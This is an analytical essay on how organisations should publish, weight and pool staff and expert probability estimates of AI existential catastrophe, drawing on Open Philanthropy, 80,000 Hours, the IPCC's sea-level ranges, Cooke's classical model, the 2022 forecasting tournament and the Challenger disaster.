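In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that would inform the thinking of a panel of its employees. It stated that, assuming AGI is developed by 2070, the panelists' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI ranged from about 5% to 50%. Their estimates of the probability that AGI would be developed by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Open Philanthropy kept the panelists anonymous so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one person's beliefs. The panel included people from both the global health and longtermist sides of the organisation.

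These are clearly the lowest and highest answers, whereas many published ranges don't make clear what their endpoints are. But the contest page didn't give the size of the panel or a median. In a panel of seven, if six people had said 5% and one had said 50%, the average would have been 11%. If one had said 5% and six had said 50%, the average would have been 44%, but the published range would have been the same. Adding a median would have helped a lot without revealing anyone's identity.

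The two ranges are also hard to combine. The panelist who gave AGI a 45% chance by 2043 may have put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or at 50%, and the two questions used different dates.

The contest succeeded the Future Fund's, which had offered prizes for moving one number from 15% down to 7% or up to 35%. Open Philanthropy couldn't use that rule because its panel already had someone below 7% and someone above 35%. It instead rewarded essays that changed a panelist's estimate, changed the shape of their uncertainty, or clarified what research would be worth doing. This was a sensible way to run a contest without an agreed baseline, although entrants had less idea what would count as success.

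### 80,000 Hours changes its estimate

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, has published three profiles of AI risk. In the first, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017) wrote, "We estimate that the risk of a serious catastrophe" caused by machine intelligence within 100 years "is between 1 and 10%". The organisation had interviewed at least five people with relevant expertise for profiles at this level of depth.

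Rob Bensinger objected to 80,000 Hours' range that year. Based on private conversations, Bensinger believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, would give a probability above 10%, even for the narrower claim that technical failures in AI safety would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. If so, the range excluded most of the specialists' estimates, and readers had no way of knowing. Bensinger added that if AI is hard to forecast, the range should have been wider, not confined to low probabilities.

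Others doubted the claim. When Bensinger repeated it in 2021, one commenter offered to bet against it, and Carlsmith, who had consulted a number of specialists, said it didn't fit well with what they had told him. Bensinger's survey that year doesn't settle the matter, because only 44 people replied. Even if the claim was true, 80,000 Hours could reasonably have given lower odds than the specialists did, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe. But it should then have told readers that it disagreed with the specialists.

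Bensinger later took the range to be mainly the median view of the 80,000 Hours team, or something like it, rather than a summary of what researchers thought. If so, it may have been accurate. A median is normally one number, so the range presumably expressed the team's uncertainty or a rough order of magnitude. Still, Bensinger knew the field well and had complained about the range without being sure whose opinion it was.

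The number also changed as others repeated it. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* quoted an older version of the profile as putting the risk at "something like 10%" and credited this to "80,000 Hours' team of AI experts", so readers of the essay would have thought the figure was a forecast by specialists.

The second profile, in 2022, was much clearer. Benjamin Hilton gave an "overall guess" of around 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI within 100 years. Hilton noted separately that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%, and that 80,000 Hours was open to either being right. A post introducing the profile explained that it mainly represented Hilton's views, and that the website director and the chief executive broadly agreed with its conclusions. Readers could therefore tell the organisation's own estimate from the spread of expert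 opinion and knew who supported it, although Hilton had drawn on other people's estimates to arrive at 10%. The new figure was at the top of the old range, even though an existential catastrophe is a narrower outcome than a "serious" one.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced this profile with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which focuses on power-seeking AI and, according to Zershaaneh's announcement, relies more on recent experiments and less on theory. Its section on how likely a catastrophe is gives no figure of the organisation's own. It says the team feels "very uncertain" and lists other people's estimates. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions gave a median of 0.3% at first and 1% after working as a team. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts gave an average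 of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

The list is accurate, but it leaves readers to combine the estimates, and they know less about the subject than the people at 80,000 Hours. From the first range, readers learn only that one reviewer thinks the danger is negligible and another thinks it is overwhelming. 80,000 Hours does rank AI as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, think that recent progress has probably raised the risk, and argue that even a 1% chance would deserve serious attention. That may be all that someone choosing a career needs, but readers can't tell from this section whether the organisation still believes its old 10% estimate.

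### Publishing all the answers

The organisers of the 2026 summit asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published much more than a range for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

| Summary of the 59 answers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 34.1% |
| Median | 25% |
| Middle half | 14% to 50% |
| Lowest and highest | 5% to 95% |

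They also gave the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, as 24.2 percentage points. With 59 people, the margin of error for the mean is about six points either way, giving a range of roughly 28% to 40%. If four times as many people with equally varied views had answered, the margin would have halved. The margin measures only how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of people like these. A newspaper could truthfully report any of the three ranges, 5–95%, 14–50% or 28–40%, and each would give readers a quite different impression of how much the leaders agree.

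The distribution shows that the most common answers were between 20% and 29%, and that nine people, or 15%, answered 70% or more. Those nine help explain why the mean is so much higher than the median. Publishing only the middle half or the full range would have hidden how many people gave such high answers.

Some of the spread came from the question's wording. The organisers also printed some of the comments, which show that respondents read "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The question also covered causes other than AI, and one respondent had been thinking partly of nuclear war.

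Publishing a full distribution doesn't make the respondents representative. One critic argued that the summit had mostly invited people from one cluster of opinion, which the critic guessed made up perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser partly accepted this, but not the suggestion that the event's reading material had swayed many answers. A reader compared the results with the 2022 tournament's forecasts of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The reader left out seven people who answered exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the remaining answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The tournament's question was narrower, but someone who saw only the summit's figures would probably not have guessed that so many informed people gave answers far below 5%.

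A small organisation can't copy this approach and keep its staff anonymous, because colleagues could easily work out who gave each answer on a chart of four. It can still publish the number of people who answered, the median and the exact question.

### A range that left out the ice sheets

A range for a measurable quantity can be shown to be wrong, unlike a range for the probability of a single event. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes ranges for sea level rise. It has struggled for decades with how to account for the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which could raise the sea much further if their ice starts to flow faster into the ocean.

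The IPCC's first three reports left rapid ice flow out of their tables of projections because the authors thought it improbable. In 2001 they called a major loss of ice from West Antarctica "very unlikely" during the 21st century. Glaciers then began to speed up in Greenland, after one lost its floating tongue, and in the Antarctic Peninsula, after an ice shelf collapsed (IPCC 2007). The computer models didn't include all the processes responsible.

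In 2007, the IPCC couldn't agree on how much rapid changes in ice flow might add to sea level rise. Its report that year projected a rise by the 2090s of 0.18 to 0.38 metres in the lowest scenario and 0.26 to 0.59 metres in the highest, ranges it described as the middle 90% of model results. These projections assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003, and the heading of the summary table warned that they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

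The omitted effect could have raised the projection by more than it lowered it. The IPCC calculated that the rise would be 0.02 metres smaller if the recent acceleration was temporary, and up to 0.17 metres larger if the acceleration grew with the temperature. The text of the summary, reproduced by RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, warned that "larger values cannot be excluded", but the IPCC included neither adjustment in its totals. Although the IPCC had become less sure about the ice, the published ranges were even narrower than in 2001, mainly because other parts of the calculation had improved.

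In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) used interviews and IPCC documents to find out how this had happened. New data were the main cause, but how the IPCC selected its writing teams and divided the chapters between them also made agreement harder. Nobody they interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Authors elsewhere in the same assessment published wide ranges when they disagreed, for example on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. O'Reilly and her co-authors suggest that the sea-level team could have done the same and drawn attention to the lack of consensus.

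The climate scientist Judith Curry (2012) agreed in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. She wanted the IPCC to include every plausible scenario, even rough calculations, and to say, at least in words, how likely each one was. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) saw the ice sheets as a case of scientists "erring on the side of least drama", which they attributed to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism.

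The authors had a respectable reason for their choice. Lowe and Gregory later wrote in *A sea of uncertainty* that the evidence still didn't show whether sea level rise could exceed the projections, and some people at the time praised the authors for refusing to give a likelihood that the science couldn't support. But many readers paid more attention to the published numbers than to the warning. Even without a number for the ice sheets, the authors could have put "at least" before the upper end of the range.

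### Two ranges in place of one

The IPCC's next report, in 2013, called its sea-level ranges "likely". On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, and "very likely" means 90% to 100%. The sea-level authors took the middle 90% of model results but gave that range only about a 66% chance of containing the true value, because the models might be missing something. They added in a note that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by up to several tenths of a metre more.

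Few users understood this. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) looked at five regional reports that had used the 2013 figures without help from an IPCC author. Four took the range to have a 90% chance of being right, one used the official 66% to 100%, and none used the meaning its authors had intended. Four of the five tried to allow for extra ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's note as the reason. These were specialists writing for governments, so ordinary readers are unlikely to have done better.

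The 2021 report combined several probability distributions in a "p-box", which works much like keeping everyone's probabilities in a set. Suppose one model gives a 66% chance of a rise between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, with 17% on either side, and another gives the same probabilities for 0.6 to 1.0 metres. The combined range runs from the lower bottom end to the higher top end, 0.5 to 1.0 metres. Under either model, the chance that the true rise lies inside this range is at least 66%.

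Each new model can only widen such a range, so the authors had to decide which ones to include. They made two ranges, and the main one covered only processes that they could project with at least "medium confidence". ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* gives the projected rise by 2100 as 0.28 to 0.55 metres with very low emissions and 0.63 to 1.01 metres with very high emissions. The bottom of the range for very high emissions is above the top of the highest range from 2007, though the scenarios and dates differ slightly.

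The second range, marked "low confidence", also used a survey of ice-sheet experts and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The authors drew its upper end as a dashed line on the main chart for policymakers. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes their conclusion that they could not rule out a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" with very high emissions. They gave no probability for it. An organisation where one person's estimate is extreme could similarly publish a main range next to a wider one that includes that estimate.

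A range can mislead if the views inside it are far apart. For the year 2300 with very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gave a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres. A single range of 1.7 to 16.2 metres would make 8 metres look like a reasonable middle estimate, although it lies outside both ranges. In this case it is better to report the two ranges separately and explain why they differ.

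Kopp and colleagues expect the 2021 format to make planners' work easier, but several of them helped write that year's report, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the format works. The report also gives low-confidence ranges only for low and very high emissions, and current policies put the world somewhere between the two.

The high-end case may be too pessimistic. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024) reports a modelling study that found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century highly unlikely. If later research confirms this, the IPCC can lower the dashed line without changing its main range.

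## Giving some judgements more weight

An organisation can give some staff members' judgements more weight than others. The four Open Philanthropy answers average about 35% with equal weights, but the average drops to 25.5% if the colleague who answered 6% gets half the total weight and the others share the rest. That colleague might deserve extra weight for doing better on test questions or for knowing more about AI. In practice, people also get extra weight because they are in charge. The best forecaster may know little about AI, and the director may be neither a good forecaster nor an expert.

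### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known system for weighting experts by tested accuracy. Analysts have since used it to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, volcanoes and contaminated food.

The analyst adds some test questions from the same field to the questions the organisation wants answered. The experts must not know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst has to know them already or find them out soon afterwards. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the true number was 200).

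For every question, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The analyst then calculates two scores from the test questions. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. With ten questions, such a person has a 26% chance of missing two or more, a 7% chance of missing three or more, and less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of missing seven or more. The full score also depends on how often the true values fall above and below the medians. The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well with ranges too wide to be useful.

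The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives each expert a weight in proportion to the result, as in this invented example.

| Expert | Misses out of 10 | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 | 65% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 35% |
| C | 7 | 0.000009 | 4 | 0.00004 | 0% |

Expert C's narrow ranges don't help, because calibration scores vary much more than informativeness scores. Calibration scores in a typical panel of five differ by a factor of about 10,000 (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). Experts below a cutoff get no weight, and a computer picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. The organisation's answer is then the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions, which is linear pooling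 with unequal weights.

### Tests against equal weights

The weights will look good on the questions used to calculate them, so researchers calculate them from about 80% of the test questions and see how well the combined forecast does on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, and the weighted forecast had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 26 of them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted forecast scored better in 42.

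Unequal weighting scored better overall than equal weighting because its ranges were narrower, and so more informative. This more than made up for its slightly worse calibration on the held-out questions, where it averaged 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. An engineer choosing between designs may accept that trade-off, but an organisation that worries about catastrophes might prefer the wider ranges because it is trying to avoid surprises.

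Earlier tests had found no clear advantage for the weights. In one, the weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later one covering 40 studies found no significant difference. These tests removed one question at a time, which Cooke considers unfair to the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads exactly half the time. The two experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of tails then falls from 50% to 32%, and the test scores that forecast on the tail that was removed. The objection is sound, though Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the larger comparisons. Eggstaff and colleagues also found that the weights did better, using 62 mostly older studies.

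The differences between experts seem to be real. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies gave ranges so badly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject them. To see whether luck could explain who did well, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas only two or three would be expected if the differences were luck.

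Individual weights can still be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 16 test questions to weight 20 experts. When the researchers recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 of those questions, seven of the experts each got all the weight with some sets and none with others. It would be hard to tell a colleague that their opinion gets no weight because of which three questions were left out.

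An organisation can get much of the benefit without any test questions if it asks everyone for ranges, averages the resulting distributions with equal weights and takes the median. If it averages everyone's best guesses instead, its errors are typically 1.46 times as large as with this method and 1.65 times as large as with the fully weighted forecast. In the beef study, the average best guess was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to the true value of 200.

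### Test questions for unprecedented events

The classical model assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the questions that matter. This is hard to check, because organisations turn to experts when they have no other data. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends test questions about the same subject whose answers will become known soon after the experts reply. It treats questions about past events in a related subject as a last resort.

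Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. No data existed for this combination, so the analysts asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster species and about another parasite in the same species. Hanea and Nane admit that nobody yet knows how well experts can extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. They also want test questions to have the same format as the real ones, because people who are good at one kind of estimate may be bad at another.

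The closest available test questions for an existential catastrophe resemble it much less than one oyster resembles another. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". An organisation could test its staff on industrial accidents or past pandemics, but it would have to guess whether skill at those carries over to AI. The classical model also scores ranges for quantities, whereas a catastrophe forecast needs a single probability, which has no width to score.

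Forecasts of near-term AI progress are easier to test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of how each type of forecaster does. An institution could reasonably use the results to decide whose estimates of when powerful AI will arrive should count most. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be bad at judging whether governments would contain a dangerous system, so the same weights shouldn't automatically apply to the rest of the argument.

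### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt to compare subject knowledge with forecasting skill on these questions. It ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams.

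Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers paid people partly for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

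| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, so their medians are much less precise than the superforecasters'. Suppose a funder will act only if the extinction risk by 2100 is above 2%, and it estimates that risk with a weighted average of the two groups' medians. It would have to give the AI experts at least 62% of the weight to act.

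Part of the disagreement was about when advanced AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI in the tournament, and the AI experts gave 6%, compared with 2%. In odds, the gap shrank from a factor of about nine to about six, so most of it remained when both groups made the same assumption about arrival. But both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks.

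The people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth at this gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that was only five people. If people with this skill also make more accurate long-range forecasts, that would justify giving more weight to low estimates. Hadshar reports some evidence that they make more accurate short-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried others were. However, the superforecasters predicted others' forecasts better than the experts did only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just have known their friends' opinions.

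### Whose forecasts came true

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than members of the public, but individuals in either group did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so pooling helped much more than choosing the most accurate group.

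The experts did better on AI. On four questions about AI progress, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. One outcome was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given it a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, and were more accurate where progress was fast.

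Other evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts underestimated it too, but by less than superforecasters and the public. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions with million-dollar prizes. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those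 problems.

An organisation should therefore give AI experts more weight than superforecasters on how fast AI will advance, and perhaps treat even the experts' dates as too late. It's much less clear that the experts deserve more weight on the chance of extinction. Superforecasters' answers to the later survey suggest that they would put this chance at about 1% if they accepted that AGI is coming soon, which is still well below the experts' estimate. The rest of the gap concerns what happens after AGI arrives, which none of the resolved questions tested.

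Superforecasters may be becoming more worried, at least about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey in which they gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts' median was 62%.

### Open Philanthropy's prize

In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded the tournament's organisers $75,000. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

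The results seriously challenged the estimates from Open Philanthropy's panel. All the panel's members had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 5% or more, assuming AGI by 2070. On the same assumption, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Extinction is a narrower outcome, which explains some of the difference, but even the AI experts' 6% was near the bottom of the panel's range.

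There is no public evidence that the tournament changed Open Philanthropy's estimates. The announcement gave no new ones, and the essay contest's organiser said elsewhere that the funder had no single view on such questions, so there was no official estimate to change. The organiser also said that the winning essays hadn't shifted the judges' views much as a group, though the tournament's prize was separate from that contest. The closest thing to a measurement is the eight-week adversarial collaboration in 2023, where the concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Open Philanthropy staff had recommended some of those participants.

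A funder can reasonably reward work that doesn't change its mind. But it would have been useful to ask the same panel for new estimates after they had read the results, because those estimates would have shown how much weight the staff gave to superforecasters. For instance, a panelist at 20% who gave the superforecasters' 1% half the weight would have moved to 10.5%.

### Managers and engineers at NASA

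The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

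The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in that many flights was 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and less than one in a million if management's figure was right.

No weighted average of estimates near 1 in 100 can produce 1 in 100,000, so the official figure can't have come from weighting the engineers' estimates. Feynman offered two explanations. Managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, or they may have believed the number because they hardly talked to their own engineers. The distortion needn't have been outrageous at any one point. If an estimate passes through four layers of management and each makes it about six times smaller, 1 in 100 becomes less than 1 in 100,000.

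Managers also misread their own record. O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had eroded on earlier flights, and officials took the survival of those flights as a sign that the design could tolerate the damage. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's reply that in Russian roulette, the first safe shot "is little comfort for the next".

Rank can justify giving someone's judgement more weight when it brings information. A director who hears from every department may know about a problem that no single engineer can see. Before adopting the director's estimate, an organisation should ask what the director knows that the specialists don't. If the specialists hear the answer and still estimate 1 in 100, the director's rank adds nothing to the evidence.

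Having an interest in the answer doesn't make somebody wrong. The leaders of AI companies gain from predictions of rapid progress, and many people dismissed their forecasts for that reason. Yet Todd found that the forecasts were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

An official figure can also be far from the specialists' estimates for good reasons. An organisation whose AI specialists all say 3% or more may publish 0.38% because it considers superforecasters better judges of rare events. In other cases, such as the Future Fund's 15%, the figure is one person's credence. Readers need to know whose judgement the organisation adopted and why.

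### Who becomes an expert

People often choose to work on a risk because they think it is high. This makes the average specialist more worried than the average person who has looked at the same arguments. Suppose half the people who study the case for a certain catastrophe put its probability at 2% and half put it at 20%, for an average of 11%. If those at 20% are nine times as likely to take a job in the field, nine out of ten specialists will say 20%, and the specialists' average will be 18.2%.

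Selection is a reason to discount specialists' estimates but not to ignore them, since people who spend years on a subject also learn about it. An organisation could try to separate the effects of selection and learning by asking its specialists what they believed before they joined, or by asking informed people who considered the field and chose another.

The tournament's experts were probably an unusual group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which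 might also make them readier to accept arguments for AI risk.

The experts and superforecasters seem to differ in temperament as well as in knowledge. Participants who rated the risk from AI higher also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear war higher. The experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' estimate, although effective altruists usually consider that risk small compared with the risk from AI.

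In 2026, a different panel of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The tournament's experts had said 5% and 12%. AI had advanced faster than most people expected in between, which would normally raise estimates, so the choice of experts may explain much of the drop. But the questions weren't worded identically, and opinions may have changed for other reasons.

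Superforecasters are selected too, for accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. Over such periods, most dramatic events don't happen and most trends continue, which is why the rule that predicted no change did so well in the tournament. People who instinctively expect little to change will build good records on such questions, but the same instinct could mislead them if AI transforms the world within a few decades.

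### Counting the same opinion twice

When colleagues influence one another, an organisation that averages their estimates may count some opinions several times. Suppose the best-known member of a team of five has studied the question and thinks the risk is 40%. The other four have each thought about it separately and would say 4%. If everyone reports their own view, the average is 11.2%.

Suppose instead that the four have heard their famous colleague's number and move halfway towards it. They now say 22%, and the average is 25.6%. The famous colleague's judgement has 60% of the influence on this average, 20% directly and 40% through the four who deferred. The answers also look more consistent, since the gap between highest and lowest has halved from 36 percentage points to 18, but nobody has learned anything new about the risk. Each of the five may have behaved reasonably, but it is a mistake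 to average their answers as if they were independent.

Mutual adjustment doesn't always change the average. If all five had moved halfway towards the team's average of 11.2%, the famous colleague would have said 25.6% and the others 7.6%, and the average would have stayed the same. But the spread would have halved, so the team would have looked more certain than it was. The average shifts when people defer more to some colleagues than to others, which is normal in an office with a well-known expert or a respected boss.

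In principle, the organisation can work out what a colleague's estimate was before they deferred to someone else. A colleague who says 22% after giving half the weight to a 40% estimate started at 4%. But people rarely know how much they have deferred, and a small error changes the result. If the true share was 45%, the same colleague started at about 7%. Asking everyone for two numbers from the beginning is easier, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and the other on everything they know, including what their colleagues think. The organisation should then pool the numbers based on each person's own reading.

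Even the first set won't be completely independent, because staff read the same published estimates. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have drawn participants towards that number. Some of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument may also have taken part in the tournament, so an organisation that treats the two results as independent could be counting some people twice.

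AI forecasters also raise this problem. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and in September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. The median for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, almost the same as the tournament experts' 12%. The models have presumably read the tournament's results, along with much other writing about AI risk. Their forecast may still contain new information, but an organisation that already gives weight to the experts' 12% shouldn't treat it as independent.

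## Stating only what a decision requires

An organisation can often act without its staff agreeing on a probability. A funder considering a safety project needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the project's cost, and staff whose estimates differ widely may still agree on that. They can then publish only what they agree on.

### Working out the threshold

The decision threshold is the probability above which an action is worth its cost. If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, a project that removes a share *r* of the risk reduces the expected loss from *p* × *L* to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, a saving of *p* × *r* × *L*. The project is worthwhile if this saving is more than its cost, *c*, so the threshold is *c* / (*r* × *L*).

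If a project costs $1 million and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $40 million, it is worth funding when the chance of that catastrophe is above 1 / (0.5 × 40), or 5%. All four Open Philanthropy staff would favour the project, including the one who answered 6%. Open Philanthropy could announce that it puts the risk above 5% without anyone having to give up their own estimate.

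If the project removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 25%. Three of the four would still favour the project. The average and the geometric pool are also above the threshold, but the extremized pool, at 22%, is below it. The table shows how the decision changes with the project's effect.

| Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Staff in favour | Pooled figures above the threshold |
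|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | Four | All |
| 25% | 10% | Three | All |
| 10% | 25% | Three | Median, average, geometric pool |
| 7% | 36% | Two | Median |
| 4% | 62.5% | None | None |

Staff disagreement affects this decision only when the threshold for approval falls within the range of staff estimates. If the project removes more than about 42% of the risk, everyone is in favour, and if it removes less than 5%, nobody is. The choice between the average and the geometric pool changes the verdict only if the project removes between about 7.1% and 8.3% of the risk. Hardly anyone can estimate a project's effect that precisely, so the staff would do better to discuss whether the project works than how to pool their probabilities.

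Colleagues may well also disagree about how much of the risk the project would remove. One who puts the risk at 50% but thinks the project would remove only 2% of it expects a saving of $0.4 million and should vote against. One who puts the risk at 6% but thinks the project would remove half of it expects a saving of $1.2 million and should vote in favour. The first colleague's combination of views is plausible, since people who think AI is very dangerous often think so because they expect safety work to fail. An organisation that asks only about the probability of catastrophe could therefore misjudge who supports the project.

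The cost should also include what else the money could do. If the funder's other projects save $3 for every $1 they cost, this one has to save $3 million to be worth funding, and the threshold for halving the risk rises from 5% to 15%. The colleague who puts the risk at 6% would then oppose it. But if the funder has already set aside money for AI safety and is choosing between two projects that cost the same, it should pick the one that removes more of the risk, and the staff don't need a probability to make that choice.

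The loss from an existential catastrophe is so large that the threshold might seem too low to matter. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) modelled a planner who acts on behalf of humanity and weighs the potential growth from advanced AI against the chance of extinction. They found that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology if nobody could eliminate the risk. That preference for holding back depends on how much the model assumes people gain from becoming enormously rich. If those gains have no upper limit, the planner may accept some risk of extinction, but would still pay a lot to lower it.

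That is a strong argument for spending more on safety in general, but it doesn't settle whether to make a particular grant, because a single grant removes very little of such a risk. If the loss in the example were $40 billion instead of $40 million, and a $1 million grant removed one ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold would again be 25%.

### The Future Fund's thresholds

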